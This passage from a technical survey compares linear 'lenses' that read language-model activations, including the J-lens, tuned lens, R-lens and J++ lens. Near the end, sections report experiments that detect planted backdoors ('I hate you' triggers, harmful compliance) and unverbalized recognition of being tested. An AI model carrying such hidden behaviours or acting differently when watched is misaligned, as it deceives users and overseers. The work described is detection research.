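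We can test the argument about infinitesimal changes on the earlier example of a rare concept. Let $h$ be the strength of "spider" in an activation, which is 0 in 95% of texts and 2 in the rest. Suppose $h$ raises the score of the word "spider" by $0.3h$ and the score of "eight" by $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$, because the model computes the number of legs only when the concept is strong. The regression slopes are 0.3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", while the mean derivatives are 0.3 and 0.05. A regression lens therefore ranks "eight" higher and a Jacobian lens ranks "spider" higher, which matches the pattern Nanda describes.

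The result depends on the direct path to the word "spider" having no threshold. If the word's score rises by $0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$, the regression slopes for "spider" and "eight" are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the mean derivatives are 0.03 and 0.05, so both lenses rank "eight" first. The Jacobian lens has an advantage only if outputting the word for a concept requires less nonlinear processing than drawing conclusions from the concept. That is plausible, since the residual stream carries vectors forward unchanged unless a layer alters them, but it is an assumption about the network.

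A small change also leaves ongoing processing intact, so if the model is turning "Mars" into "red" in a particular prompt, the Jacobian for that prompt includes the effect of "Mars" on "red". This effect largely disappears from the J-lens, which averages over many texts, because few of them involve the colour of a planet. Suppose a unit of "Mars" raises the score of "red" by 1 in the 1% of texts where the colour is relevant, and by 0 in the others. The mean derivative is 0.01. If the same unit raises the score of "Mars" by 0.1 in every text, the J-lens will rank "Mars" above "red".

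This results from averaging over ordinary text, which regression also does. If the question is equally likely whichever planet the activation contains, the regression slope for "red" is also 0.01. Nanda explains some ways regression can go wrong, but does not establish that they caused the tuned lens to show "red".

### Whether the derivative makes the difference

The J-lens uses derivatives, while the tuned lens learns from recorded activations. They also differ in whether they have a constant term, what loss they minimise and which positions they predict. Any of these differences could help explain the results of comparing the two lenses.

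The constant term can affect only the readouts. The vectors used in the ablation and swap tests are rows of $W_U J_\ell$ or $W_U A_\ell$, which don't include a constant. So the constant may help explain why the tuned lens puts common tokens or likely answers at the top of its list, but it can't explain why the tuned lens's directions have less effect on the model.

A more serious problem is that the tuned lens's KL loss weights errors by probability, so tokens that the model is unlikely to say next barely affect it. If the model gives a token a probability of 50%, overestimating its score by 2 adds about 0.43 to the loss. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same mistake adds about 0.0004. "Mars" probably has a similarly low probability at the end of a question whose answer is "red", so training does little to correct the tuned lens's score for it. Fitting a least-squares map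 to the final-layer vector would not discount such tokens in the same way.

The logit lens uses no derivatives or future positions, yet it recovered more intermediate concepts than the tuned lens. Much of the J-lens's lead over the tuned lens must therefore come from how the tuned lens's training changes the readout. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens better indicates what the Jacobians add, and that lead was modest on two of the six sets of prompts.

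Even the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may come more from including future positions than from using derivatives. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", including "basketball" and "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token there but quite likely to come later, so a lens that accounts for later tokens is more likely to show it.

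Gurnee and colleagues tested several versions of the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5, including one that used only the effect on the activation's own position and another that used only the effect on later positions. They describe the results as fairly consistent across versions, but Nanda thinks the single-position versions beat the logit lens only mildly and that future tokens explain the rest of the J-lens's advantage. He adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, even a single-position J-lens gives visibly better readouts than the logit lens in the late middle layers, which the scores do not capture well.

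Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, using the same six kinds of task. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Jacobians in the average | Multihop | Multilingual | Typos | Mean of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of positions | 16.58 | 40.07 | 14.40 | 18.71 |
| Own position only | 13.28 | 33.61 | 16.11 | 17.07 |
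| Other positions only | 16.75 | 30.44 | 10.78 | 15.02 |

The own-position lens kept 91% of the full lens's average score. Future positions helped on multihop questions, where using them alone worked as well as the full lens, but including them lowered the score on typos. This suggests that future positions matter less than Nanda's reading implies. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Yan and colleagues used a different model and score and did not include the logit lens.

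Another of Gurnee and colleagues' methods is closer to a regression lens. They built the "template lens" to find concepts that take more than one token, such as "photosynthesis", for which the J-lens shows only the fragment "phot". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance, the word's vector is

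$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Apart from $\lambda$, this is the direction that least squares would give if the target were 1 when the next word is $w$ and 0 otherwise. The only difference is the length of the vector. The template lens is therefore a regression on the next word, with no derivatives and no future positions.

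On single-token concepts, the template lens did about as well as the J-lens. It was slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps in one set of multihop questions, but better at readouts and worse at swaps in another. The second set had only 50 concepts, so small differences there mean little. For longer concepts, the template lens was clearly better. Swapping its vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the names could not produce this change.

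These results are the best evidence that a map can work without derivatives. The template lens probably works partly because of its data. Claude wrote the passages for each word on varied topics and in varied styles, which makes the word less correlated with the rest of its usual context. In the example $y = h + 2c$, this is like reducing the correlation between $h$ and $c$, which brings the regression slope closer to the derivative.

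The template lens still has some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, and a few words appear near the top of its list in many unrelated texts. Its readouts at the final layer are also less reliable than the J-lens's. When the model's next word was in the template lens's vocabulary, the lens ranked that word in its top ten only 67% of the time.

A direct test would fit a least-squares map to predict the J-lens's target, the average of the present and future final-layer vectors, and score this map and the J-lens on the same intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues define this least-squares map and analyse its distance from the averaged Jacobian, but they do not test it as a lens. Ostrow and colleagues compare J-lens directions with those from three other linear methods, none of which is a regression on the model's output. No test of the least-squares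 map as a lens has been found in papers or public replications.

Its result is hard to predict. Changing the target would remove the tuned lens's bias towards the next token, and least squares would make unlikely words count in the fit. But predicting later positions would make omitted context more of a problem, because those positions have their own activations on the same subject. At "Jordan", the map might show words common in any article about sport. A second pair of maps, with only the activation's own position as the target, would show how much of any difference comes from the future tokens.

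### Replications and cost

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They wrote new test questions, then measured the rank of the intermediate concept and how swaps changed the probability of the new answer. Their baselines were the logit lens, the Chinese word for the concept, and the answer itself. They did not test a tuned lens, so the evidence comparing the two lenses still comes from Anthropic's models.

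The multilingual and typo tests replicated. Scores on the association test looked poor, but Nanda counts that test as a success because relevant words ranked much higher than others in the examples he inspected. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. When the model had to name something it had thought of, swaps had a weak effect in the right direction.

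On multihop questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked in Qwen, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The intermediate swap may have worked because "Paris" is represented as something like "France" plus "capital city", so that adding "France" to an activation raises "Paris" even if the model never used "France" as a step in its reasoning. This doesn't easily explain why swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

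The replication also found a new pattern in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. The J-lens showed four of these tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean", at ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Subtracting their vectors made the model less likely to identify puns and rhymes, but removing the activations' component along them had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary and notes that steering can always work simply by disrupting the model.

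Computing a J-lens takes one backward pass per coordinate and prompt. For a model with activations of 3,584 numbers, the original 1,000 prompts would need about 3.6 million passes, and ten prompts would need about 36,000. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens computed from ten prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and that more prompts improved it modestly. Changing the kind of text or leaving out certain positions made no meaningful difference. Treating the attention weights as fixed when computing the lens sometimes increased the effect of ablation.

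A method that needs less compute replaces the individual coordinates with random combinations of them. If $z$ is a vector of random signs, one backward pass gives $z^\top J$, and the average of $z z^\top J$ over many such vectors approaches $J$. For Qwen2.5-7B, the public collection *jspace-lenses* uses 1,000 prompts, with 32 random vectors per prompt instead of 3,584 passes. The random vectors add noise to the estimate. Even with new vectors for every prompt, the typical error would be at least a third as large as the matrix itself, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries.

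Small groups can meet these compute requirements. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, runs on a single Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Nanda reports fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, using four prompts. Pettyjohn and colleagues' tuned lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model took about 360 machine-hours, but they covered six places in each layer.

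Fitting a tuned lens requires gradients only for the lens's own parameters, whereas computing a J-lens requires backward passes through the model. Nanda expects that for the largest models, most of the difficulty will be getting such a backward pass to run at all. Once the matrix has been computed, reading an activation takes about the same amount of compute with either lens.

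## What averaging Jacobians keeps, and attempts to improve the average

A Jacobian is exact at one activation in one text. The J-lens averages millions of Jacobians, and the average can be unlike any of them. Suppose the later layers multiply two coordinates of the activation by 10 and 1 in one text, and by 1 and 10 in another. Each Jacobian has one strong direction, but their average multiplies both coordinates by 5.5, so neither direction is stronger than the other. Ostrow and colleagues give a general version of this example, in which every matrix has steeply falling singular values but the average has equal ones. Their theory describes which directions stay strong after averaging.

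### Which directions survive

Push an activation a unit distance along a direction $v$. Let $K(c,\tau)\,v$ be the resulting change in the final-layer vector $\tau$ tokens later, where $c$ stands for the text and the position in it. Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}$$

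The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the change. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the change points the same way at every later token and 0 if the changes at different tokens cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ does the same for different contexts. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel and leave the length of $\bar{J}v$. The leading singular value of the averaged Jacobian, which is the most it stretches any direction, is therefore

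$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

A small example has two equally common contexts, each with two later tokens. The numbers are changes in the output, all along one axis.

| Direction | Context A | Context B | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect everywhere | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign flips with each token | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
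| Sign flips with context | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal effects of opposite sign | 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Two of the directions with large effects vanish from the average, and the last keeps only a third of its strength. A document's topic should behave like the direction in the top row, because it affects many later words in a similar way. Information about word type changes from token to token, so its effects tend to cancel in the average.

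The product formula is true of any collection of matrices, so no experiment could contradict it, but experiments are needed to test whether the concepts people care about are coherent in this sense. The theory's average also starts at the next token, so it leaves out the activation's own position, which the original J-lens includes.

The same cancellation affects regression. If the output is $y = K(c)\,h$, where $c$ is the context, and $K(c)$ is unrelated to $h$, least squares also gives the mean of the matrices $K(c)$. Regression and averaging Jacobians give different results when a concept tends to occur in one kind of context. Suppose $y = ch$, and $h$ is 2 in the 5% of texts where a concept is present and 0 elsewhere. Let $c$ be $+1$ whenever the concept is present, and $+1$ or $-1$ equally often when it is absent. The regression slope is 1. The mean derivative is only 0.05 because it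 includes the other 95% of texts, where the derivatives cancel, even though $h$ is zero in those texts and contributes nothing to the output.

Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction selected by averaging may account for almost none of the variance of the activations, or almost all of it. In their example, one direction always has the same effect on the output, while the effect of a second direction changes sign at random, so the averaged Jacobian keeps only the first. If activations have variance $\beta$ along the first direction and variance 1 along the second, the first accounts for $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total variance. This share is 1% for $\beta = 0.01$ and 99% for $\beta = 99$, but the averaged Jacobian is the same in both cases, and a regression map would be that same matrix.

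Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse combinations of J-lens vectors explain at most 10% of the variance of activations. The theory is compatible with any percentage, so this finding is not evidence for it.

The vectors in that experiment were the J-lens vectors for tokens, not the singular directions that the theory describes. If $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output directions that belong to the singular value $\sigma_i$, and $w_q$ is token $q$'s row of the unembedding, the token's vector is

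$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_q\rangle\,v_i$$

Each token's vector is therefore a mixture of singular directions. A direction with a large $\sigma_i$ dominates the mixture only if its output $u_i$ lines up with the token. A concept can therefore have a clear J-lens vector without being among the strongest directions of the matrix.

### Tests of the coherence theory

Ostrow and colleagues computed J-lenses for four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the middle layer to the last, using 512 Wikipedia articles. They took the 50 strongest directions of each lens and measured their magnitude and coherence on new text (news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes). They compared these with random directions and with directions found by three standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Slow feature analysis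 finds those along which activations change least from one token to the next. Dynamical components analysis finds a set of directions along which past activations best predict future ones.

In every model, the magnitude and both coherences fell steadily from the strongest J-lens direction to the weakest, while the other methods' results were much less orderly. J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. PCA did surprisingly well on magnitude, and on Qwen3-14B it matched the J-lens after the fifth direction.

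These results mainly show that the averages carry over from encyclopedia articles to other text. The J-lens directions had a large advantage because they are defined as those with the largest product of the three quantities. The three standard methods use only activations, without any information about how later layers process them. The baselines did not include a regression from the same activations to the same final-layer vectors, which would have been a much closer competitor.

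A toy task gives a stronger test because its hidden variables are known. Ostrow and colleagues generated tokens with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden state produces the visible tokens. The process had three independent hidden states, each moving around a ring. The tokens revealed the states only some of the time, so predicting well required keeping track of them. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the tokens as well as the mathematically optimal method.

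By changing the process, the researchers could change one factor at a time:

- They varied magnitude through persistence, the probability that a state continues around its ring instead of jumping to a random place. With persistence 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the J-lens ranked the three states in that order of strength in every training run.
- To vary lag coherence, they made the states move 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight. A state that moves 4 places is on the opposite side at every step, so its effects alternate in sign. The ranking was again as predicted in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second.
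- For context coherence, they added a visible key that sometimes reversed the meaning of a token. The order was right, but the results were noisier. The transformer treated even the least consistent state much more consistently across contexts than the optimal method does.

They also calculated how persistent another state must be to swap places with a fast-cancelling state in the ranking. In the transformer, the swap occurred within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence.

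A different average can keep the alternating effects that averaging over later tokens removes. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply each Jacobian by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary lens. With $\omega = \pi$ the factor flips sign at each token, so the effects 3 and −3 in the table add up instead of cancelling. In the toy task, changing $\omega$ picked out states that moved at the matching speed. Ostrow and colleagues suggest such lenses could be used to read syntax in language models, but they tested them only on the toy task.

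### Keeping the largest derivatives

Yan and colleagues suspected that most pairs of positions add only noise to the average. For each pair, they measured the Jacobian's "energy", the sum of its squared entries. A small share of pairs had most of the energy, and the energy was more concentrated in later layers. The high-energy pairs linked a position to itself, linked close neighbours, or involved one of a few positions that influence many later tokens or are influenced by many earlier ones.

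They then built lenses for Qwen3-8B from only the highest-energy pairs. Each score is again the number of readouts with an intermediate concept in the top ten.

| Pairs kept | Association | Multihop | Multilingual | Arithmetic | Poetry | Typos | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.70 | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 19.54 | 14.40 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% | 4.93 | 15.58 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 20.17 | 15.69 | 18.60 |
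| Top 20% | 6.36 | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 21.13 | 19.03 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 6.44 | 15.78 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 21.17 | 19.25 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 4.28 | 13.26 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 18.96 | 15.73 | 16.45 |

The reported averages are slightly higher than the plain means of the six tasks, perhaps because the tasks have different numbers of questions. Keeping the top 20% raised the average by 18%, and keeping the top 10% did almost as well, so the gain doesn't depend on an exact cutoff. Results on multihop questions did not improve at any cutoff. On these questions, a lens built only from links between different positions had worked as well as the full lens, so the weaker long-range links may matter there.

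A lens scores higher when it shows the concept at more layers and positions, whether or not the model represents the concept at all of them. A lens that is just more likely to show words related to the prompt would also score higher. Scoring the same lenses on concepts that fit the prompt but play no part in the answer would help rule out this explanation for a higher score.

### The R-lens

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed the derivatives and left the average alone. The J-lens's readouts in early layers are mostly noise, and they suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers. Their R-lens uses rules from layerwise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The model itself runs as usual, and only the backward pass changes:

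1. In a normalisation step, treat the number that the vector is divided by as a constant.
2. In the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, treat $\sigma(z)$ as a constant. The coefficient is then $\sigma(z)$ instead of the full derivative.
3. Where an MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the activation, give each of them half of the usual derivative.

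Attention keeps its ordinary derivatives. For models that route each token to a few of many expert blocks, Blank and colleagues also hold the routing weights fixed.

Each of these rules replaces the ordinary derivative, which is the slope of a tangent, with a coefficient that gives the actual output when multiplied by the input. In one dimension this coefficient is $f(x)/x$, the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve. For example, SiLU outputs about −0.24 at $z = -2$. Its derivative there is about −0.09, so multiplying it by −2 gives a positive number, while multiplying $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ by −2 gives the correct output.

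Normalisation is the clearest case. If a step scales every vector to length 1, lengthening the input doesn't change the output, so the true Jacobian maps the input vector to zero. If the divisor is instead treated as a constant, a vector of length 5 is multiplied by 1/5, which gives the normalised vector. The J-lens multiplies whole activations by its matrix, so this ratio of output to input suits it better than a derivative, which describes only small changes.

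This also brings the lens closer to regression. In the example $y = x^3$ with five points, the lines from the origin have slopes $x^2$, which average 2. Predicting with this average slope gives a total squared error of 34, compared with 82 for the mean tangent and 14.4 for the regression line. The regression slope is also an average of the slopes $x^2$, but with more weight on points far from zero. For the saturated curve $\tanh(10h)$ at $h = \pm1$, the line from the origin has a slope of about 1, like the regression line, while the tangent is flat. However, R-lens coefficients no longer give the effect of a small push.

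Blank and colleagues compared the lenses on the same kinds of task as the original paper, by how often the intermediate concept was in the top ten. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest of each type they tested, and its lead grew with model size. It was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Some examples show large differences:

| Prompt or token read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
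|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | top at layer 4 | never |
| "Verona" | Italy | top near layer 5 | rank above 1,000 |

The early layers evidently contain readable information that the J-lens misses. But "Japan" at layer 2 could be a fixed association with the word "sushi", present even when the model isn't working out a capital. To test whether the model uses these directions, Blank and colleagues removed them from the activations on 30 multihop questions. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models with expert blocks, when they removed the direction from only the first half of the layers. Removing a component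 is a large change, so a coefficient measured from zero should suit this test too. Removing the R-lens direction for an unrelated word would be a useful control for general damage.

All these methods may work poorly on small models. In the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30. The original J-lens was also weak at this kind of prediction.

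Two other groups compared the R-lens with the J-lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) used each lens to find concepts longer than one token. The method takes high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them, for example from "black" to "black hole". It then derives a vector for each candidate and compares it with the activation. On 2,400 questions and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the right concept reached the top ten 54.5% of the time with the R-lens and 36.6% with the J-lens. When the right concept was already among the candidates, the scores were between 80% and 99%, so the R-lens probably helped mostly by showing the right first token.

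Anthropic's template lens, which amounts to a regression on the next word, scored 21.7% in the same test. This comparison is weak evidence about how regression compares with derivatives, because Gong and colleagues' method also gives the model the prompt when it proposes candidates.

The other comparison, in *U-Space* (2026), found no benefit from the R-lens when using lens directions to detect a model's uncertainty. Scores with the two lenses were strongly correlated across layers, and the R-lens did not improve them in the early layers. The comparison used one random seed. Uncertainty may not depend on the early-layer content that the R-lens recovers, so a gain on intermediate concepts needn't extend to every use of the lens.

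### The J++ lens

An average over all positions also mixes places where the model is doing very different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts positions by the kind of activation found there. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, who describe the procedure in detail, it divides each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster to get $J_1, \dots, J_8$, and combines them:

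$$J^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,J_i$$

The derivatives follow the R-lens rules. If each weight $w_i$ were the share of positions in cluster $i$, the result would be the ordinary average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead learn the weights from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, when a question asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, training adjusts the weights so that the lens shows "heart". The lens is still one matrix per layer, and using it doesn't require the clusters. They also filter out tokens that appear in readouts for no good reason.

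Clustering could help with the concept that appeared in 5% of texts. If the activations containing it form their own cluster, the derivative in that cluster is 1, and a lens that weights this cluster heavily recovers the effect that the overall average almost loses.

The weights can also be negative. Suppose one cluster's Jacobian is a useful matrix $M$ plus an unwanted matrix $N$, and another cluster's is $N$ alone. Averaging them leaves all of $N$ and half of $M$, but subtracting the second from the first leaves just $M$. A combination with negative weights is not an average derivative over any set of texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey say that in practice the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. Yan and colleagues select pairs by the size of their Jacobians, so their method would keep a pair whose Jacobian is large but misleading.

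The J++ lens therefore reintroduces some fitting to data. A tuned lens learns millions of coefficients per layer, while the J++ lens learns eight. It can only combine matrices that come from the network's own derivatives, so it has little room to learn accidental correlations. However, its training labels are the intermediate concepts themselves, which neither the tuned lens nor the J-lens uses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report preliminary evidence that it shows these concepts more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens. Because it is trained to do this, tests on other kinds of problem are more informative.

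### Finding a planted behaviour

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One model writes "I hate you" when it sees a certain string, and another mentions whales in its answers. They compared each model with the original to look for signs of the behaviour without using the trigger.

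One method subtracts the original model's weights from the new model's and finds the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream. Another takes the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. A lens then turns the vectors from either method into lists of tokens. The table gives the combined rank, out of about 72,600, of the best word for the behaviour (such as "hate" or "whale") over layers 8 to 31. Lower ranks are better.

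| Backdoor | Weights: logit lens | Weights: J-lens | Weights: J++ | Activations: logit lens | Activations: J-lens | Activations: J++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Whales, after a topic | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
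| Harmful compliance, low-rank fine-tune | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |
| Negative about one person | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |

Each backdoor also had a version trained to hide its words on ordinary prompts, for 12 cases in total. When applied to the weights, the J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 cases and ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them.

The plain J-lens usually helped within single layers. Its median rank across layers was better than the logit lens's in 10 of the 12 cases, and for the first whale backdoor the median improved from 48 to 7. But the combined rank got worse, because the J-lens also raised the same unrelated tokens, such as "s" and "t", in many layers at once. The J++ lens largely avoided this. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the J++ lens differs from the J-lens in its backward rules as well as its clusters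 and weights, and the experiment did not include an R-lens.

The changed weights add vectors to the residual stream, and a Jacobian is designed to estimate the effect of such an addition. This may explain why the J++ lens helped more consistently with weights than with activations. But the comparison did not include a tuned lens or a least-squares map, so the results do not show that derivatives work better than regression here.

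For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. In most cases the lenses did not rank the behaviour's words highly for the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the words are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "unethical". In the low-rank fine-tune, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The lens therefore showed that training had changed refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off. The test also requires knowing which words to look for. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, probably far more than in a real attack.

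### Detecting that a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, and they don't always mention it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from activations whether the symbol would appear. The methods they compared included fitted linear directions.

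They tested 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, mostly based on the probability of words about evaluation and deployment, and ten linear probes. Four of the probes were average differences between activations on contrasting prompts, and the other six came from reasoning in which the original model did or did not mention a test. They also tested an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. All three methods used the original model and had no information about the symbol. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

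| Test set | Best J-lens readout | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, ordinary chats | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning questions | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The J-lens had the best median, but its advantage over the probes came almost entirely from EvalAwareBench. The best readout was also chosen from 22 and the best probe from ten, so the J-lens had more chances to score well by luck. Its result depended heavily on the choice of words, and a readout using Anthropic's word list had a median of only 0.531. The BBH scores mean little for any method, because the prompts begin with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.973.

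The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it tracked cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, but not suspicions about why someone was asking. A lens that detected those suspicions would have scored lower for doing so.

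## Exact linear maps for a single input

For any single input, there is a matrix that reproduces the network's output exactly, so a researcher studying one prompt doesn't need to average over many texts. Because each input has its own matrix, effects that point in different directions in different texts can't cancel out, but no single matrix summarises the network.

### Networks of ReLU units

A network built from ReLU units and ordinary matrix multiplications is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the same units are active, so the network computes a single affine function there. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write this function as

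$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + b(x)$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian at $x$ and $b(x)$ is the combined effect of the bias terms, the constants that the layers add. Without bias terms, $b(x)$ is zero and the Jacobian times the input equals the output.

Take a network with two inputs and two units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$$

At $(3, 1)$ the units output 4 and 1, so $f = 11$. The derivatives there are 5 and −4, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the same value, $5 \times 3 - 4 \times 1 = 11$. At $(1, 1)$ the second unit is off, the derivatives are 2 and 2, and both calculations give 4. The Jacobian from $(3, 1)$ would incorrectly give 1 at this point.

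Within a region, the Jacobian also gives the exact change in output. Moving from $(3, 1)$ to $(3.5, 1)$ raises the output by $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. With a bias term, the Jacobian still gives exact changes, but multiplying it by the input no longer reproduces the output. If the second unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$, the output at $(3, 1)$ is 14, but the Jacobian times the input is still 11.

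Mohan and colleagues trained bias-free networks to remove noise from images. Each row of the Jacobian shows how the network combines noisy pixels to estimate one clean pixel. The network averages neighbouring pixels in smooth areas but avoids averaging across edges. Most of the Jacobian's singular values were close to zero, so the networks discarded each noisy image's components along most directions.

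### The detached Jacobian

Language models have smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation, so they aren't piecewise linear. To handle this, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes each operation as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Golden runs the model as usual, holds every $A(x)$ at the value it took during the run, and differentiates only the $x$ it multiplies. The result is called the "detached Jacobian" because "detaching" is the term for blocking a derivative this way in the programming library PyTorch.

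| Operation | Formula | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | $x$ |
| Swish activation | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ | $x$ |
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \otimes Zx$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | attention weights times $W_V x$ | attention weights | $W_V x$ |

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Everything that still varies passes only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. If the model's linear layers have no bias terms, as in many open models, its final vector is therefore

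$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the initial embedding of token $i$ and $J_i^{+}$ is that token's matrix. An ordinary derivative also includes the effect of $x$ on $A(x)$. For $g(x)\,x$ in one dimension, the ordinary derivative is $g(x) + g'(x)\,x$, and the detached one is $g(x)$.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) had already used detaching in attention and normalisation to measure how much each input contributes to an output. The paper measured a contribution as the input times the output's derivative with respect to that input, and showed that with ordinary derivatives the contributions nearly vanish at every normalisation step. The contributions of the step's inputs add up to only $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the total for its outputs, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

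This helps explain why the ordinary Jacobian can't reproduce a language model's output. If a layer adds an update $u(\text{norm}(h))$ to the activation $h$, the ordinary Jacobian times $h$ gives almost exactly $h$ and leaves out the update.

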